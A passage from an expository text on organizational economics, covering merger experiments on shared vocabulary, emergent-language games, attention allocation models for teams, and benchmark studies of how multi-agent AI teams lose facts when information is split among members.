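|---|---|
| First round | 249 |
| Last five rounds before the merger | 52 |
| First round after the merger | 130 |
| Rounds 1–5 after the merger | 111 |
| Rounds 6–10 after the merger | 61 |

All 11 groups took longer in the first five rounds after the merger than in the last five before it. In the first merged round, the new employee took 146 seconds. The manager's original employee, who already knew the manager's names for the pictures, took 114 seconds because the manager was busy explaining them to the newcomer. By the fourth round, both employees took about 80 seconds.

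One manager's pair had called a picture "coffee mugs", while the new employee's pair had called it "cupboard in back". The manager and the new employee spent nearly a minute on it. The new employee found the right picture and asked whether there was a cupboard, but the manager, by now annoyed, told her to just look for the mugs.

To test whether merged groups were slower simply because the manager had two listeners, Weber and Camerer also ran five sessions with groups of three who had worked together from the start. These groups were as fast as the pairs throughout the 20 rounds. The switch from a rotating manager before the merger to a fixed one afterwards did not matter either, because further sessions with a fixed manager throughout gave the same results. The conflict between the two codes is therefore the most likely cause of the delay.

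The merged group needed only three people to do the work of four. If wages are fixed, that saves a quarter of the labour cost, so a merged group that takes 69 seconds is as efficient as two pairs that take 52. The merged groups took longer than 69 seconds for five rounds and less time from the sixth onwards. A firm that expected to stay merged for a long time would therefore have gained, even though the merged groups' average time never returned to the pairs' 52 seconds.

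Participants underestimated how much the merger would slow the work. Before they knew who would be in the merged group, they saw both pairs' times for every round and predicted the group's average over the next ten rounds. Anyone left out of the group would receive $10 for a prediction within 3 seconds of the actual average, or $4 for one within 20 seconds. The pairs had recently averaged 52 seconds a round. The average prediction for the merged group was 69 seconds and the actual average was 86, so participants expected about half of the slowdown that occurred. Of the 43 predictions that Weber and Camerer analyzed, 33 were too optimistic.

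The participants also blamed one another. On a nine-point scale of competence, the new employees gave their old partners an average of 6.7 and their new managers 4.8. The managers' old partners rated the new employees below the managers, although they recognized that the new employees had the harder job. With only 11 groups, some of the other differences in ratings could be due to chance. Still, the people who knew most about the situation tended to mistake a difference in vocabulary for a lack of ability.

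### Whether merged groups recover

Ten rounds may be too few to show whether the loss is permanent. In Munyan and Camerer's *Code Creation in Endogenous Merger Experiments* (2005), merged groups eventually performed as well as groups that had never merged, according to Crémer and colleagues. If so, the loss is temporary and lasts while the merged group builds a new code, so it matters most to groups that change members often.

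In the published version, which has the same title, Feiler and Camerer (2010) describe how participants built a code and then bid the extra payment they wanted for joining a merged group. The two lowest bidders joined. On average, participants judged the cost of merging fairly accurately, but those who joined were too optimistic. Suppose joining will cost each person $4 in lost earnings, and four people estimate the cost at $2, $3, $5 and $6. Their average estimate is right, but if each bids the amount they expect to lose, the people who guessed $2 and $3 will join and lose money. Feiler and Camerer call this an "organizational winner's curse". Something similar may happen when firms merge, if the most optimistic managers are the ones who go ahead.

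In these experiments, everyone in a merged group hears the same conversation. When three people talk only two at a time, each pair can end up with a different name for the same picture. The three are more likely to settle on one name if the third person can listen to the other two, and pairs work faster and make fewer mistakes when all three use the same name.

Real organizations can also design a common code instead of waiting for one to develop. Crémer and colleagues describe the Broad Institute, a genomics centre in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where scientists and engineers could not understand one another's technical language. In 2002 and 2003 the institute introduced a common vocabulary from statistical process control, with terms for concepts such as the risk and variability of a process. Coordination improved and took less of managers' time. This account comes from an interview with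 the director of the institute's sequencing operations. It suggests that a designed code can work, but one case can't establish how often designed codes succeed.

### One inventor or several

Camerer and Weber also tested whether a code works better when one person invents it. They put Carnegie Mellon students in groups of four. In each group, a manager described 4 target pictures out of 8 to three employees. In half the groups the same person was always the manager, and in the rest the role rotated. An employee earned 60 cents a round, minus a cent for each second and ten cents for each mistake, and the manager earned the employees' average. The 34 sessions involved 160 students, including some who joined late.

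Times fell from about a minute to about 15 seconds over 20 rounds. Groups with a fixed manager were faster from the second round on and made no more mistakes than the others. Their names for the pictures were slightly shorter (20.6 characters against 23.8), but the difference was only weakly significant. When ten of the groups received a new set of pictures, which made their old names useless, the speed advantage of those with a fixed manager grew, apparently because they had become better at inventing names.

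In the other 24 groups, a fifth person joined as an employee after round 20. Established employees still did better under a fixed manager than in the rotating groups, but newcomers made more mistakes. In three of the twelve groups with a fixed manager, the manager largely gave up on the newcomer, who then averaged between 1.8 and 3.4 mistakes a round over the last five rounds. No manager in the rotating groups did this. People who have taken turns explaining pictures may be more patient with a confused listener, although Camerer and Weber did not test that explanation separately.

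In 12 more sessions, the groups named pictures and then decided how much of their own money to put into a common pool. Members of the rotating groups had earned less from the pictures but contributed more to the pool. Camerer and Weber treat this result as tentative.

### Codes made of letters that cost money

The picture-naming groups spoke English, so they started with thousands of words in common. Selten and Warglien (2007) removed this advantage in *The emergence of simple languages in an experimental coordination game* by pairing 152 people through computers at the University of Trento and allowing them to communicate only with strings of a few letters.

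Both partners saw the same geometric figures, which differed in shape, in the symbol inside and sometimes in colour. Each partner privately assigned a string of letters to every figure. The computer then picked one figure and one partner as the sender, and transmitted the sender's string for that figure. If the other partner had given the figure the same string, each earned 10 talers, worth 20 euro cents. The sender paid for each letter, usually 2 or 3 talers, whether or not the strings matched. After each of the 60 rounds, the partners learned how their strings compared and could change their codes. The two were nearly a team, since they wanted to agree and each was equally likely to be the sender, but only the sender paid for each message.

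Many pairs failed to develop a common code. When only two letters were available at first and three later, 5 of 19 pairs had one at the end, compared with 28 of 57 when up to six letters were available. The difference is suggestive, but one this large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time. Two letters are in principle enough to name any number of figures, as in binary code, but people then have to give the same letter different meanings in different positions. Selten and Warglien think that people find such systems hard to invent, and point out that positional notation for numbers also came late in history.

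Pairs did better when one partner made most of the changes to the code and the other changed little. Suppose one partner calls a circle R and the other calls it S. If both switch to the other's letter after a failure, they still disagree, so only one of them should switch. The experiment didn't assign a leader, so pairs that settled into these roles early avoided many failed messages. Pairs whose codes cost less to use also tended to earn more.

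### When it pays to combine parts

Some codes had a *compositional grammar*, in which each part of a message has a fixed meaning and the parts always come in the same order. If R means circle, S means triangle, M means dot and Z means cross, then RM is a circle with a dot and SZ is a triangle with a cross. A code can also be arbitrary, with a separate string to memorize for each figure. The table compares the two kinds of code for six figures, where R and S cost 2 talers each and M and Z cost 3 each.

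| Figure | Compositional code | Cost | Cheapest arbitrary code | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | R | 2 | R | 2 |
| Circle with dot | RM | 5 | M | 3 |
| Circle with cross | RZ | 5 | RR | 4 |
| Triangle | S | 2 | S | 2 |
| Triangle with dot | SM | 5 | Z | 3 |
| Triangle with cross | SZ | 5 | SS | 4 |
| Average | | 4 | | 3 |

The arbitrary code saves one taler per message. A successful message earns the partners 20 talers between them, so the compositional code is worth its extra cost only if it raises the success rate by more than 5 percentage points. That is unlikely once the partners have memorized all six strings. Selten and Warglien did find that efficient arbitrary codes often did better when the same figures kept recurring. Of 113 pairs (counting repeat sessions separately), 47 finished with a common code, and 32 of those codes had no grammar.

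A grammar helps when new figures are added. Halfway through the first session, five pairs had compositional grammars and five had codes with some other regular pattern. When more figures were added, all five pairs with compositional grammars extended their codes without changing the old strings, and none of the other five did.

Selten and Warglien then gave 17 pairs a second session. After some practice with the features, the pairs had to communicate about 36 new figures, each only once, so they could not learn the figures by repetition. Ten letters are enough to name all 36 if three stand for the values of one feature, three for those of another and four for those of a third, since $3\times3\times4=36$. Five pairs developed a grammar, always a compositional one, and earned an average of 635 talers. The other twelve averaged 211, and the best of them earned less than the worst of the five.

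Selten and Warglien did not choose which pairs would have a grammar, so part of this gap may arise because the pairs with grammars were quicker or more cooperative. They did check that practice alone didn't explain why pairs built grammars. In the second session, one in nine groups that repeated the original task produced a grammar, compared with four in six groups that faced new figures. People seem able to build such a code but rarely do so until they need to describe new things.

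### Shorthand between a person and an AI assistant

These experiments show that shorthand depends mainly on both sides remembering their earlier exchanges. All the participants were people, so the results do not show whether an AI model would shorten its own messages over repeated rounds. A model might never produce shorthand even if it is good at understanding a partner's.

Suppose a person needs 60 words to describe the kind of report they want, but only 3 once the assistant knows a name for it. Twenty requests take $60+19\times3=117$ words if the assistant remembers the name throughout. If the requests are split evenly across four conversations and the assistant forgets the name between them, they take $4\times(60+4\times3)=288$ words. Without a name, they take 1,200. These figures understate the disadvantage of forgetting, because they assume that one description establishes a name, whereas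 the students needed several rounds.

An assistant that starts afresh is like the new employee after a merger, except that the managers knew the employee was new. A person who has worked with the same assistant for weeks may not realize that it remembers none of that work, and may keep using the short name. "Uday Rao" would do little harm, since an assistant that doesn't recognize the name has reason to ask. "PowerPoint" is riskier because it already has an ordinary meaning, and even a perfectly aligned assistant might respond by making slides.

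Storing the names would solve this if the assistant keeps each person's names separate. The pairs in Weber and Camerer's experiment had three different names for one picture, and the many people an assistant serves will use the same short name to mean many different things. The assistant could also adopt the person's wording and leave any changes to them, which would avoid the double switching that hurt Selten and Warglien's pairs. A stored list of names is of little use for requests that never repeat. For those, the person and the assistant would do better with a few terms they can recombine, such as one for the audience, one for the length and one for the format.

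## Giving scarce attention to a few tasks

A team with a good code still cannot discuss everything, because its members have limited time to talk and listen. James March and Herbert Simon, in *Organizations* (1958), described two ways of making people's work fit together. Under *coordination by plan*, everyone keeps to a schedule set in advance. Under *coordination by feedback*, people pass on new information as they work and adjust to one another. Plans require less communication, and March and Simon expected organizations to rely on them more when conditions are stable and predictable. But people who keep to a plan cannot act on what they learn along the way.

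Dessein and Santos (2006), in *Adaptive Organizations*, describe a Kodak project in which several groups worked on the parts of a camera at the same time, starting from one basic design. The groups made changes, many of them improvements, but did not tell one another, and the parts did not fit together. They built a team model of this problem. Dessein, Galeotti and Santos (2016), in *Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus*, used it to study whom a team should listen to when it has too little time to listen to everyone. They found that it should often listen to only a few members, even if all the tasks are equally important.

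### How far to depart from the plan

There are $n$ tasks, each with one member in charge. The member in charge of task $i$ observes a local condition $\theta_i$, which varies around a planned value with variance $\sigma^2$. Nobody else sees it. In the camera, the plan might call for a lens barrel 30 millimetres long, and the lens engineer might discover that the glass needs 33. The engineer chooses a length $q_i$, and each colleague $j$ designs another part to fit a barrel of length $q_{ji}$. The loss from the task is

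$$L_i=\phi(q_i-\theta_i)^2+\beta\sum_{j\neq i}(q_{ji}-q_i)^2,$$

where $\phi$ is the importance of fitting local conditions and $\beta$ is the importance of the parts fitting each other.

The team spends time $t_i$ in meetings about task $i$, and these times can add up to at most $\tau$. Each colleague learns the engineer's choice with probability $r=1-e^{-\lambda t_i}$, where $\lambda$ is now how quickly people grasp what they hear. Meeting time has diminishing returns. When $\lambda t_i=1$, a colleague has a 63 percent chance of learning the choice, and doubling the time raises that chance only to 86 percent. A colleague who does not learn it assumes that the barrel follows the plan.

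Suppose the engineer moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the planned length to the ideal one. The barrel then misses the ideal by $1-\alpha$ of the gap, and an uninformed colleague misses the barrel by $\alpha$ of the gap. The expected loss is

$$\sigma^2\big[\phi(1-\alpha)^2+\beta(n-1)(1-r)\alpha^2\big].$$

A higher $\alpha$ reduces the first term and increases the second. The two effects balance when $\phi(1-\alpha)=\beta(n-1)(1-r)\alpha$, which gives

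$$\alpha=\frac{\phi}{\phi+\beta(n-1)(1-r)}.$$

This is the task's *adaptiveness*, or how strongly a member's action responds to what only that member knows. With four parts, $\phi=\beta=1$ and no meetings about the lens, $\alpha$ is 1/4 and the engineer makes the barrel 30.75 millimetres long. With $\lambda t=1$, $\alpha$ rises to 0.475 and the length to 31.4 millimetres. The engineer would choose 33 millimetres only if every colleague were certain to hear about it.

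### Why a few tasks get all the attention

Raising the chance of success $r$ by a small amount saves the team $\beta(n-1)\alpha^2\sigma^2$ times that amount. Because the saving is proportional to the square of $\alpha$, a small improvement in communication is worth four times as much for a member with an adaptiveness of 1/2 as for one with 1/4. Better communication also lets a member adapt more, which makes further communication about that member's work more valuable. Members who keep to the plan are predictable, so meetings about their work waste time, but the lack of meetings is part of the reason they keep to the plan.

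Diminishing returns to meeting time work against this concentration. Together, the two forces make adaptiveness an S-shaped function of attention. Each extra minute raises adaptiveness by more than the last as long as $\beta(n-1)e^{-\lambda t}>\phi$, and by less after that. In the camera example, the turning point comes at $\lambda t=\ln 3$, or about 1.1, where $\alpha$ is 1/2. Giving every task a little attention would leave them all on the flat early part of the curve.

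For equally important tasks, Dessein and colleagues prove that the best plan divides the time equally among $k$ *focal* tasks and gives none to the rest, which follow fixed procedures. To find $k$, note that putting the best $\alpha$ back into the expected loss reduces it to $\phi\sigma^2(1-\alpha)$. The team therefore gains in direct proportion to adaptiveness. Measured in units of $\phi\sigma^2$, the gain over having no meetings at all is

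$$k\,[\alpha(\tau/k)-\alpha(0)].$$

With four tasks and $\phi=\beta=1$, $\alpha(0)$ is 0.25. If $\lambda\tau=1$ and one task gets all the time, its adaptiveness is $1/(1+3e^{-1})=0.475$, and the gain is 0.225. If two tasks share the time equally, each has an adaptiveness of $1/(1+3e^{-0.5})=0.355$, and the total gain is about 0.209. The table gives the gain for other cases, with the best choice in bold.

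| Total attention, λτ | 1 focal task | 2 focal tasks | 3 focal tasks | 4 focal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.225** | 0.209 | 0.203 | 0.199 |
| 3 | 0.620 | **0.698** | 0.676 | 0.655 |
| 5 | 0.730 | 1.105 | **1.165** | 1.151 |
| 8 | 0.749 | 1.396 | 1.733 | **1.845** |

One focal task is best until $\lambda\tau$ reaches about 2.2, two until 3.9 and three until 5.6. A team that spreads its time over all four tasks when $\lambda\tau=1$ loses 12 percent of the best attainable gain, while a team that concentrates on one task when $\lambda\tau=8$ loses 59 percent. In this example, a team that does not know how much attention it has would therefore do better to err towards spreading it.

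The best number of focal tasks falls as tasks become more interdependent and as the total number of tasks grows. If the team has ten tasks instead of four and $\lambda\tau$ stays at 5, the best number of focal tasks drops from three to two. Each task can now be mismatched with nine others instead of three when colleagues are uninformed, so a member needs more of their attention before adapting becomes worthwhile.

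### Small changes with large effects

When tasks differ in importance, Dessein and colleagues show that the team should focus on the most important ones and give more time to those ranked higher. Whether a task gets any attention can therefore depend more on its rank than on its exact importance. Suppose that, among the four camera parts with $\lambda\tau=1$, the lens has importance $\phi=1.01$ and the other parts have $\phi=1$. The lens gets all the meeting time and has an adaptiveness of 0.478. If its importance falls to 0.99, the time goes to another part, and the lens's adaptiveness drops to 0.248. If the team always divided its time equally, the same change would lower the lens's adaptiveness only from 0.302 to 0.298.

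The team loses very little if it reacts late, since continuing to meet about the lens would gain 0.222 and switching would gain 0.225. But the lens engineer's influence depends almost entirely on whether the team switches.

A similar jump can occur when one person decides what to learn about. *Managerial Style and Attention* (Dessein and Santos, 2021) models a manager who studies marketing and operations, chooses a strategy for each and explains it to the staff. When it is important that the staff carry out a strategy accurately, the manager explains only the strategy that responds to the larger apparent change. A manager who has looked closely at marketing will usually see larger changes there, because the best estimate of something barely observed stays close to the prior. Anything the manager learns about operations is then unlikely to be used. In a complex environment, even a manager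 who knows both fields equally well should therefore study only one. A manager who studies only marketing appears biased towards it but wants only what is best for the firm. In simpler environments, or with more attention available, the manager should study both.

Job design can also switch from one extreme to the other. In their 2006 model, Dessein and Santos assume that each member hears any other with the same probability $p$, and let the firm choose how many tasks to give each employee. Employees need no messages to coordinate their own tasks, so with $s$ tasks per employee adaptiveness becomes $\phi/[\phi+\beta(n-s)(1-p)]$. With 12 tasks, $\phi=\beta=1$ and no communication, adaptiveness is 0.083 for employees with one task, 0.143 for those with six and 1 for one who does all twelve. Going from one task to six achieves only about 6 percent of the increase from one task to twelve.

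If each extra task raises labour costs by the same amount, a moderately broad job is never the best choice. Firms should then be either rigid with specialized jobs or flexible with broad ones, and a small change in conditions can move them from one type to the other. Better communication can make jobs broader at first, because it makes adapting worthwhile. Once communication is nearly perfect, further improvements allow jobs to become narrower again.

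### When attention should be spread evenly

Whether a team should concentrate its attention on a few tasks depends on how quickly the returns to attention diminish. *Attention in Organizations* (Dessein and Prat, 2015) compares different ways of modelling this. In one, local conditions are normally distributed and the team faces a limit on mutual information, the quantity behind the price-per-bit model. Each unit of attention then removes the same fraction of the remaining variance. This gives the same formula as before, apart from a rescaling of attention, so a team with little attention should still concentrate it.

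In another version, attention provides independent noisy readings of a local condition, which colleagues average. If one unit of attention halves the variance, the next halving takes two more units and the one after that takes four. Diminishing returns now outweigh the benefits of concentration at every level of attention, so an equal division is always best. In the four-task example with one unit in total, giving it all to one task brings a gain of 0.150, while dividing it equally brings 0.176.

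A team should therefore consider how its members use their time. Explaining a design until colleagues understand it resembles the first case, and taking repeated measurements resembles the second. Who talks to whom seems to matter less, because Dessein and colleagues get equivalent results when members talk one to one instead of in open meetings, and when each member has a separate limit on attention.

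### Procedures or communication

The models so far take the plan as given. In Dessein and Prat's model, headquarters can instead spend resources to develop a *standard operating procedure* for each task, which tells everyone what to expect under normal conditions. The firm can also spend resources on better communication between members. They prove that procedures and communication are substitutes, meaning that having one reduces the value of the other.

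A simplified version of their model with a single period shows why. Suppose again that there are four tasks and $\phi=\beta=1$. Other members' uncertainty about each task has two parts, each with a variance of 1. A procedure can remove the first part, which concerns normal practice, but not the second, which concerns local conditions. If the firm invests in communication, messages get through 80 percent of the time; otherwise they never do. The expected losses per task are:

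| | No communication | Communication |
|---|---|---|
| No procedures | 1.500 | 0.750 |
| Procedures | 0.750 | 0.375 |

Either investment saves 0.75 by itself but only 0.375 if the firm has already made the other. If each costs 0.5 per task, the firm should make one but not both. The two are equally good, but if the variance of local conditions doubles, communication by itself saves 1.125 while procedures still save 0.75. Communication is then the better investment, because the firm could not have written procedures that anticipated the extra variation.

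In the full two-period model, communication also becomes more attractive when conditions drift and make procedures out of date, when communicating is easy and reliable, or when good procedures are hard to write. Procedures work better when local conditions differ little from the norm, when the norm is stable, and when messages often fail. If attention is scarce, a team should use communication for the focal tasks and procedures for the rest.

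### What managers do with their time

In *What Do CEOs Do?*, Bandiera, Guiso and colleagues followed 94 chief executives of large Italian firms for a week. Dessein and Prat cite this study as finding that executives spend more than 80 percent of their working time on meetings, phone calls, events and other communication. They also cite Mankins and colleagues, who found that senior executives spend over two days a week in meetings with at least three colleagues, and that meetings take up 15 percent of an organization's collective time. These figures show that communication takes a lot of time, but they don't show whether firms concentrate attention on a few tasks, as would be optimal in the model.

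Two findings fit the model better, though other explanations are possible. Dessein and colleagues cite research by Guadalupe, Li and Wulf, which found that top executive teams in Fortune 500 firms had almost doubled in size over recent decades, mainly because firms added managers of particular functions. The model predicts this kind of change when communication technology improves and more tasks can receive attention. Dessein and Prat describe a study by Palacios-Huerta and Prat of email among the executives of a European retailer. Executives who were more central in the email network tended to have higher pay and rank, and gaps between an executive's email position and formal position predicted later promotions and dismissals. Attention and influence evidently go together, but the correlation doesn't show which comes first.

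Diaries from a much larger group suggest that the best use of a manager's time depends on the firm. *CEO behavior and firm performance* (Bandiera, Prat and colleagues, 2020) analyzed how 1,114 chief executives in six countries spent their time and found two types. "Leaders" held high-level meetings across several functions, while "managers" met with core functions individually. Firms that hired leaders performed better, although a new chief executive took three years to make a difference. The paper estimates that the productivity gap comes from mismatches between firms and chief executives.

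The most direct evidence on coordination comes from a large retailer. In *Coordination and Organization Design*, Dessein, Lo and Minami (2022) found that a more volatile local environment was associated with more decentralization only where units had little need to coordinate, and with more centralization where they had to coordinate closely. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, moving from low to high demand uncertainty reduced delegation by roughly 10 percent when the need for coordination was at its 90th percentile. This supports the trade-off between adapting and coordinating, but it does not test how many focal tasks a team should have, because in the attention model the member in charge of a task always makes the decision.

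### Volatility and team size

In the model of focal tasks, making every local condition more volatile does not change the best number of focal tasks, since $\sigma^2$ multiplies all the losses equally. *Organization Design for Complex Worlds* (Libgober 2026) shows that the best design does change when volatility rises in some respects and not in others. In its model, each worker adapts to local conditions, which are correlated with those nearby. Headquarters divides the workers into teams and tries to predict each team's average action with limited information. Larger teams leave headquarters with fewer averages to predict, but make it more costly for workers to adapt.

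Let $A$ be the share of the total variance that remains after headquarters uses its attention. If each extra teammate raises the cost of adapting by a fraction $b$ of its original level, the best team size under Libgober's conditions is $\sqrt{A/(2b)}$, as long as this is above 1. More attention lowers $A$, so the best team size falls. With $b=0.02$, it is 5 when headquarters learns nothing ($A=1$) and 4 when $A=0.64$.

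Suppose a retailer's stores have sales that rise and fall together with a variance of 6, and many small local patterns add a combined variance of 4. Headquarters watches only the common movement and removes 60 percent of its variance. That leaves $2.4+4=6.4$ out of 10, so $A$ is 0.64 and the best team size is 4. If the variance of the common movement doubles, $A$ falls to 0.55 and the best average size to 3.7. If the variance of the local patterns doubles instead, $A$ rises to 0.74 and the best average size to 4.3, because larger teams help with the variation that headquarters doesn't watch. If both variances double, the best size stays at 4.

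Libgober applies this to AI in two ways. If AI gives headquarters more capacity to process information, teams should become smaller. This would fit Jack Dorsey's explanation for restructuring the payments company Block in February 2026, which credited new "intelligence tools" and smaller, flatter teams, but an executive's account of a decision is weak evidence for its cause. If AI instead simplifies the workers' environment, teams should grow, because the large patterns that headquarters already watches would be simplified the most and the neglected ones would account for more of the remaining variation.

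### One person supervising many AI tasks

Apart from Libgober's remarks, these models concern human organizations, so applying them to a person who supervises many AI agents is an inference. Suppose ten agents each work on one part of a software product, every part has to fit the others, and each agent learns things about its own part that nobody else knows. If the team's attention passes through the person and $\phi=\beta=1$ with $\lambda\tau=5$, then by the earlier calculation the person should follow two parts closely and give the other eight agents fixed interfaces and procedures. With four agents, the person should follow three parts closely.

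A perfectly aligned agent on one of the eight neglected parts would have an adaptiveness of only 0.1. Even if it found a much better design, it would stay close to the plan because the other agents would be building to it. The person might later find the better design in the agent's notes and conclude that the agent did not care about quality. A clearer way of reporting changes might help, since it would raise $\lambda$ and let the person follow more parts, but changing the agent's goals would not.

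The advice depends on the tasks being connected. If ten agents translate unrelated documents, $\beta$ is zero, and each should adapt fully to its own document without waiting for attention. That holds only for facts the agent can see. The model does not cover cases where only the person knows what a client wants and has to tell the agent.

Concentrating on a few tasks suits a supervisor who briefs agents on a change until they understand it. Spot checks are more like noisy readings, so a supervisor who mainly samples finished work may do better to check every task a little. The model also sets each task's share of attention before anyone sees the local conditions, so it doesn't cover agents that handle routine work alone and pass only hard cases upward.

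## How teams of AI agents lose facts in transmission

Psychologists have studied groups whose members, unlike those in the attention models, don't know what they have to tell the others. In a *hidden profile*, the facts all members share favour a wrong option, and the group can find the right one only by pooling facts that different members hold separately.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three fictional candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, and the other two had four each. In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each person. Of the 18 groups with full information, 83 percent chose A, compared with only 18 percent of the 38 groups with split information.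 Members of the split-information groups could have put together all eight good points by talking, and the experimenters had warned them that their colleagues might know different things.

Discussion did not help, and support for A fell from 25 to 20 percent in one version of the split condition and from 21 to 17 percent in the other. Stasser and Titus explain this partly by chance. People mention only some of what they know, so a fact that everyone knows is more likely to come up. If each of four members has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four comes up 76 percent of the time and a fact known to only one comes up 30 percent. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer.

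*Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) reports an experiment in which groups of three chose between two professors. The groups spent more time on shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* (Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, 2008) adds that groups also fail because people cannot remember everything they hear and remember best what fits their first impression.

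### How TeamGym controls who knows what

*TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents a related test for AI agents, built from real contracts, tax rules, company filings, medical records and software. The shared facts need not point to a wrong answer, but no member can reach a correct decision alone.

The test depends on knowing exactly which facts a decision requires. Park and colleagues call a set of facts sufficient if some decision is the best one in every situation consistent with those facts. The facts in a sufficient set are *pivotal* if removing any one of them would make the set insufficient. To find such a set, they collect the passages that support the correct answer, starting from that answer and the reasoning behind it. If the reasoning doesn't settle whether a passage is necessary, a model such as GPT-5.5 tries to reach the answer without it. If the answer remains in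 doubt without the passage, the passage stays in the set. In one problem, the agents have to calculate payroll tax, and a payment of $5,012 to a worker named George is a pivotal fact.

Two human raters checked 20 of these sets. Both judged every set sufficient, and in 18 sets they also agreed that every fact was necessary. Park and colleagues used a looser test of necessity for code repair, where many patches can be correct.

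They then ran each problem in three ways. In the first, one model received all the pivotal facts. In the second, each member of a team running on the same model received one fact. In the third, the same team received source documents, and each member had to find their fact among other material. The problem, the pivotal facts and the scoring stayed the same. In both team versions, a coordinator questioned one member at a time, heard 15 replies and made the decision. Only the final decision counted, so this was a team in Marschak and Radner's sense, and no member could gain by withholding a fact.

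### What splitting the facts costs

Across eight models and 12 collections of problems, the success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower when the facts were spread across a team. It fell by another 19.9 points when members had to find their facts in documents. The table shows success rates in percent for some of the collections, averaged over the models.

| Collection | One model with all facts | Team, one fact each | Team, facts in documents |
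|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial contracts | 90.4 | 72.5 | 62.9 |
| Bank regulation | 88.9 | 47.9 | 18.1 |
| Civil lawsuits | 62.5 | 30.2 | 20.2 |
| Tax calculations | 63.6 | 37.2 | 8.1 |
| Medical records | 79.3 | 44.8 | 12.5 |
| Questions about code | 49.2 | 34.8 | 8.2 |
| Code repair | 9.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Average of all 12 | 63.4 | 40.5 | 20.6 |

Part of the first drop comes from formatting. Park and colleagues counted a reply as a failure if their software could not read it, and two Claude models produced 254 of the 280 unreadable replies in the legal problems. Leaving out all 280 reduces the communication gap on those problems from 25.5 points to 20.5.

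The gap also depends heavily on the model. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the eight, lost an average of 7 points on the eight legal and financial collections when its facts were split, but 31 points on medical records, 41 on questions about code and 53 on code repair. The length of the facts may be one reason for the difference. The average pivotal fact has about 100 *tokens* (short words or parts of longer ones) in the legal problems but nearly 3,600 in code repair, so a member has far more to condense. All eight models are older than the best ones available in late 2026, which may lose less.

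Communication explains only part of the second drop. On the tax problems, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 91 percent to 22 percent when the team's members had to find their facts in documents. But a single GPT-5.5 that received all the documents solved only 40 percent, so much of the loss came from the difficulty of finding the facts.

### Messages that are too short

Park and colleagues measured the effect of the message limit using GPT-5.5 on 53 contract and lawsuit problems in which members worked from documents. Raising the limit from 32 to 128 tokens increased the success rate from 55.3 to 78.6 percent, but raising it to 256 brought no further gain. The average pivotal fact is 116 tokens long in the contract problems and 69 in the lawsuits, so a member can quote a typical fact in 128 tokens but not in 32.

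With a 32-token limit, the teams failed 44.7 percent of the time. The longer limit cut failures by 23.3 points, to 21.4 percent. It gave members more room than they could put to good use, so the remaining failures must have other causes, such as missing a fact in the documents or misusing it afterwards.

A message can also lose information because of its form. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes one agent that knows which of two equally common connectors a customer ordered, and another that knows which one arrived. Each agent alone can only say that the order has a 50 percent chance of being correct, so sharing these probabilities doesn't show whether the connectors match, but naming the connectors does. In a test with 60 combinations of orders and products, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers, while passing on the specifications gave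 60. The two Qwen models reported their probabilities exactly, so the errors came entirely from the choice of what to report.

Which agent speaks first also affects how much they need to send. Suppose one agent has a table of 64 yes-or-no entries and another knows which entry they need. If the agent with the table must send a single message without knowing which entry is needed, it has to send about 64 bits to be reliable. If the other agent asks first, the question takes 6 bits and the reply takes 1. Chu and Shen tested this with tables of 16 and 64 entries and a limit of 64 tokens. Asking first gave the right answer in all 100 cases, compared with 74 when the agent with the table listed as many entries as would fit.

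A better code removed the advantage of asking first. When Chu and Shen compressed the whole table to fit within the limit, a single message worked just as well. However, compression gives the listener more work, much like diagnosis in the salesman model. A compressed table of 1,024 entries fitted into 256 tokens, but a Qwen model read the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases. It got all 25 right when it had more room to reason.

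### Questions that are too narrow

Even with a good channel, a coordinator can miss facts that its members hold if it asks them for too little. Park and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models on 59 finance problems, comparing their coordinator with a *round robin*, in which members take turns responding to the whole problem. The round robin's success rate was 17.8 percentage points higher when each member had one pivotal fact, and 31.4 points higher when one member had all but one of the facts.

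In that version, 99.2 percent of the members whose facts were needed did speak, so the coordinator had not overlooked the member with most of the facts. It missed facts because it chose its questions from short public descriptions of the members. Members with several facts had six-word descriptions but had facts on an average of 3.4 topics. One "service proceeds and cybersecurity operations reviewer" also had facts about cryptocurrency exposure and share-based pay. In the model of focal tasks, the team's main decision is whom to listen to, but this coordinator listened to the right member and asked about only part of what that member knew.

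To test this explanation, Park and colleagues reran the conversations with the same speakers in the same order and changed only the questions. With the original questions, concentrating the facts widened the round robin's lead by 15.5 points. Adding a list of the topics each member had facts about, and asking for evidence on each, reduced that increase to 5.9 points. Replacing every question with "It is your turn to contribute" eliminated the increase. A person supervising several agents could make the same mistake, because an agent that answers a specific question accurately may leave out something the person didn't know to ask about.

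### Messages that get in the way

More messages can also make a decision worse. In 44 tax problems, Park and colleagues gave one member all but one of the pivotal facts, another member the remaining one, and the rest none. The two members with pivotal facts did not have to search documents for them. Everyone sent a message at the same time.

The team succeeded 69.9 percent of the time when the other members also had no documents, but 21.2 percent of the time when they had documents to read. Park and colleagues then deleted the messages from members without pivotal facts, left the remaining messages unchanged, and had the model decide again. Success rose to 68.9 percent.

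A longer message limit would not have prevented this loss, because the model making the decision already had the messages that produced the right decision. It failed to pick them out. The experiment does not show whether the extra messages did harm because they were long, distracting or contradictory. Something similar may happen to people. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) cites research in which an AI facilitator led human groups to share more information but did not improve their decisions.

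Members can help the decision-maker by combining facts before passing them on. In another test on 79 problems, Park and colleagues took a list of the facts that members had communicated accurately and added the members' correct inferences. This raised success by 14.6 to 17.7 points when a Qwen3 model made the decision, but by 5.7 to 8.2 points when GPT-5.5 did. Members who hear one another can also spread each other's mistakes. Removing sentences that built on another member's earlier error raised success by 1.3 to 7.6 points, though the effect was clear for only one of the two Qwen3 models.

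### Facts that nobody mentions

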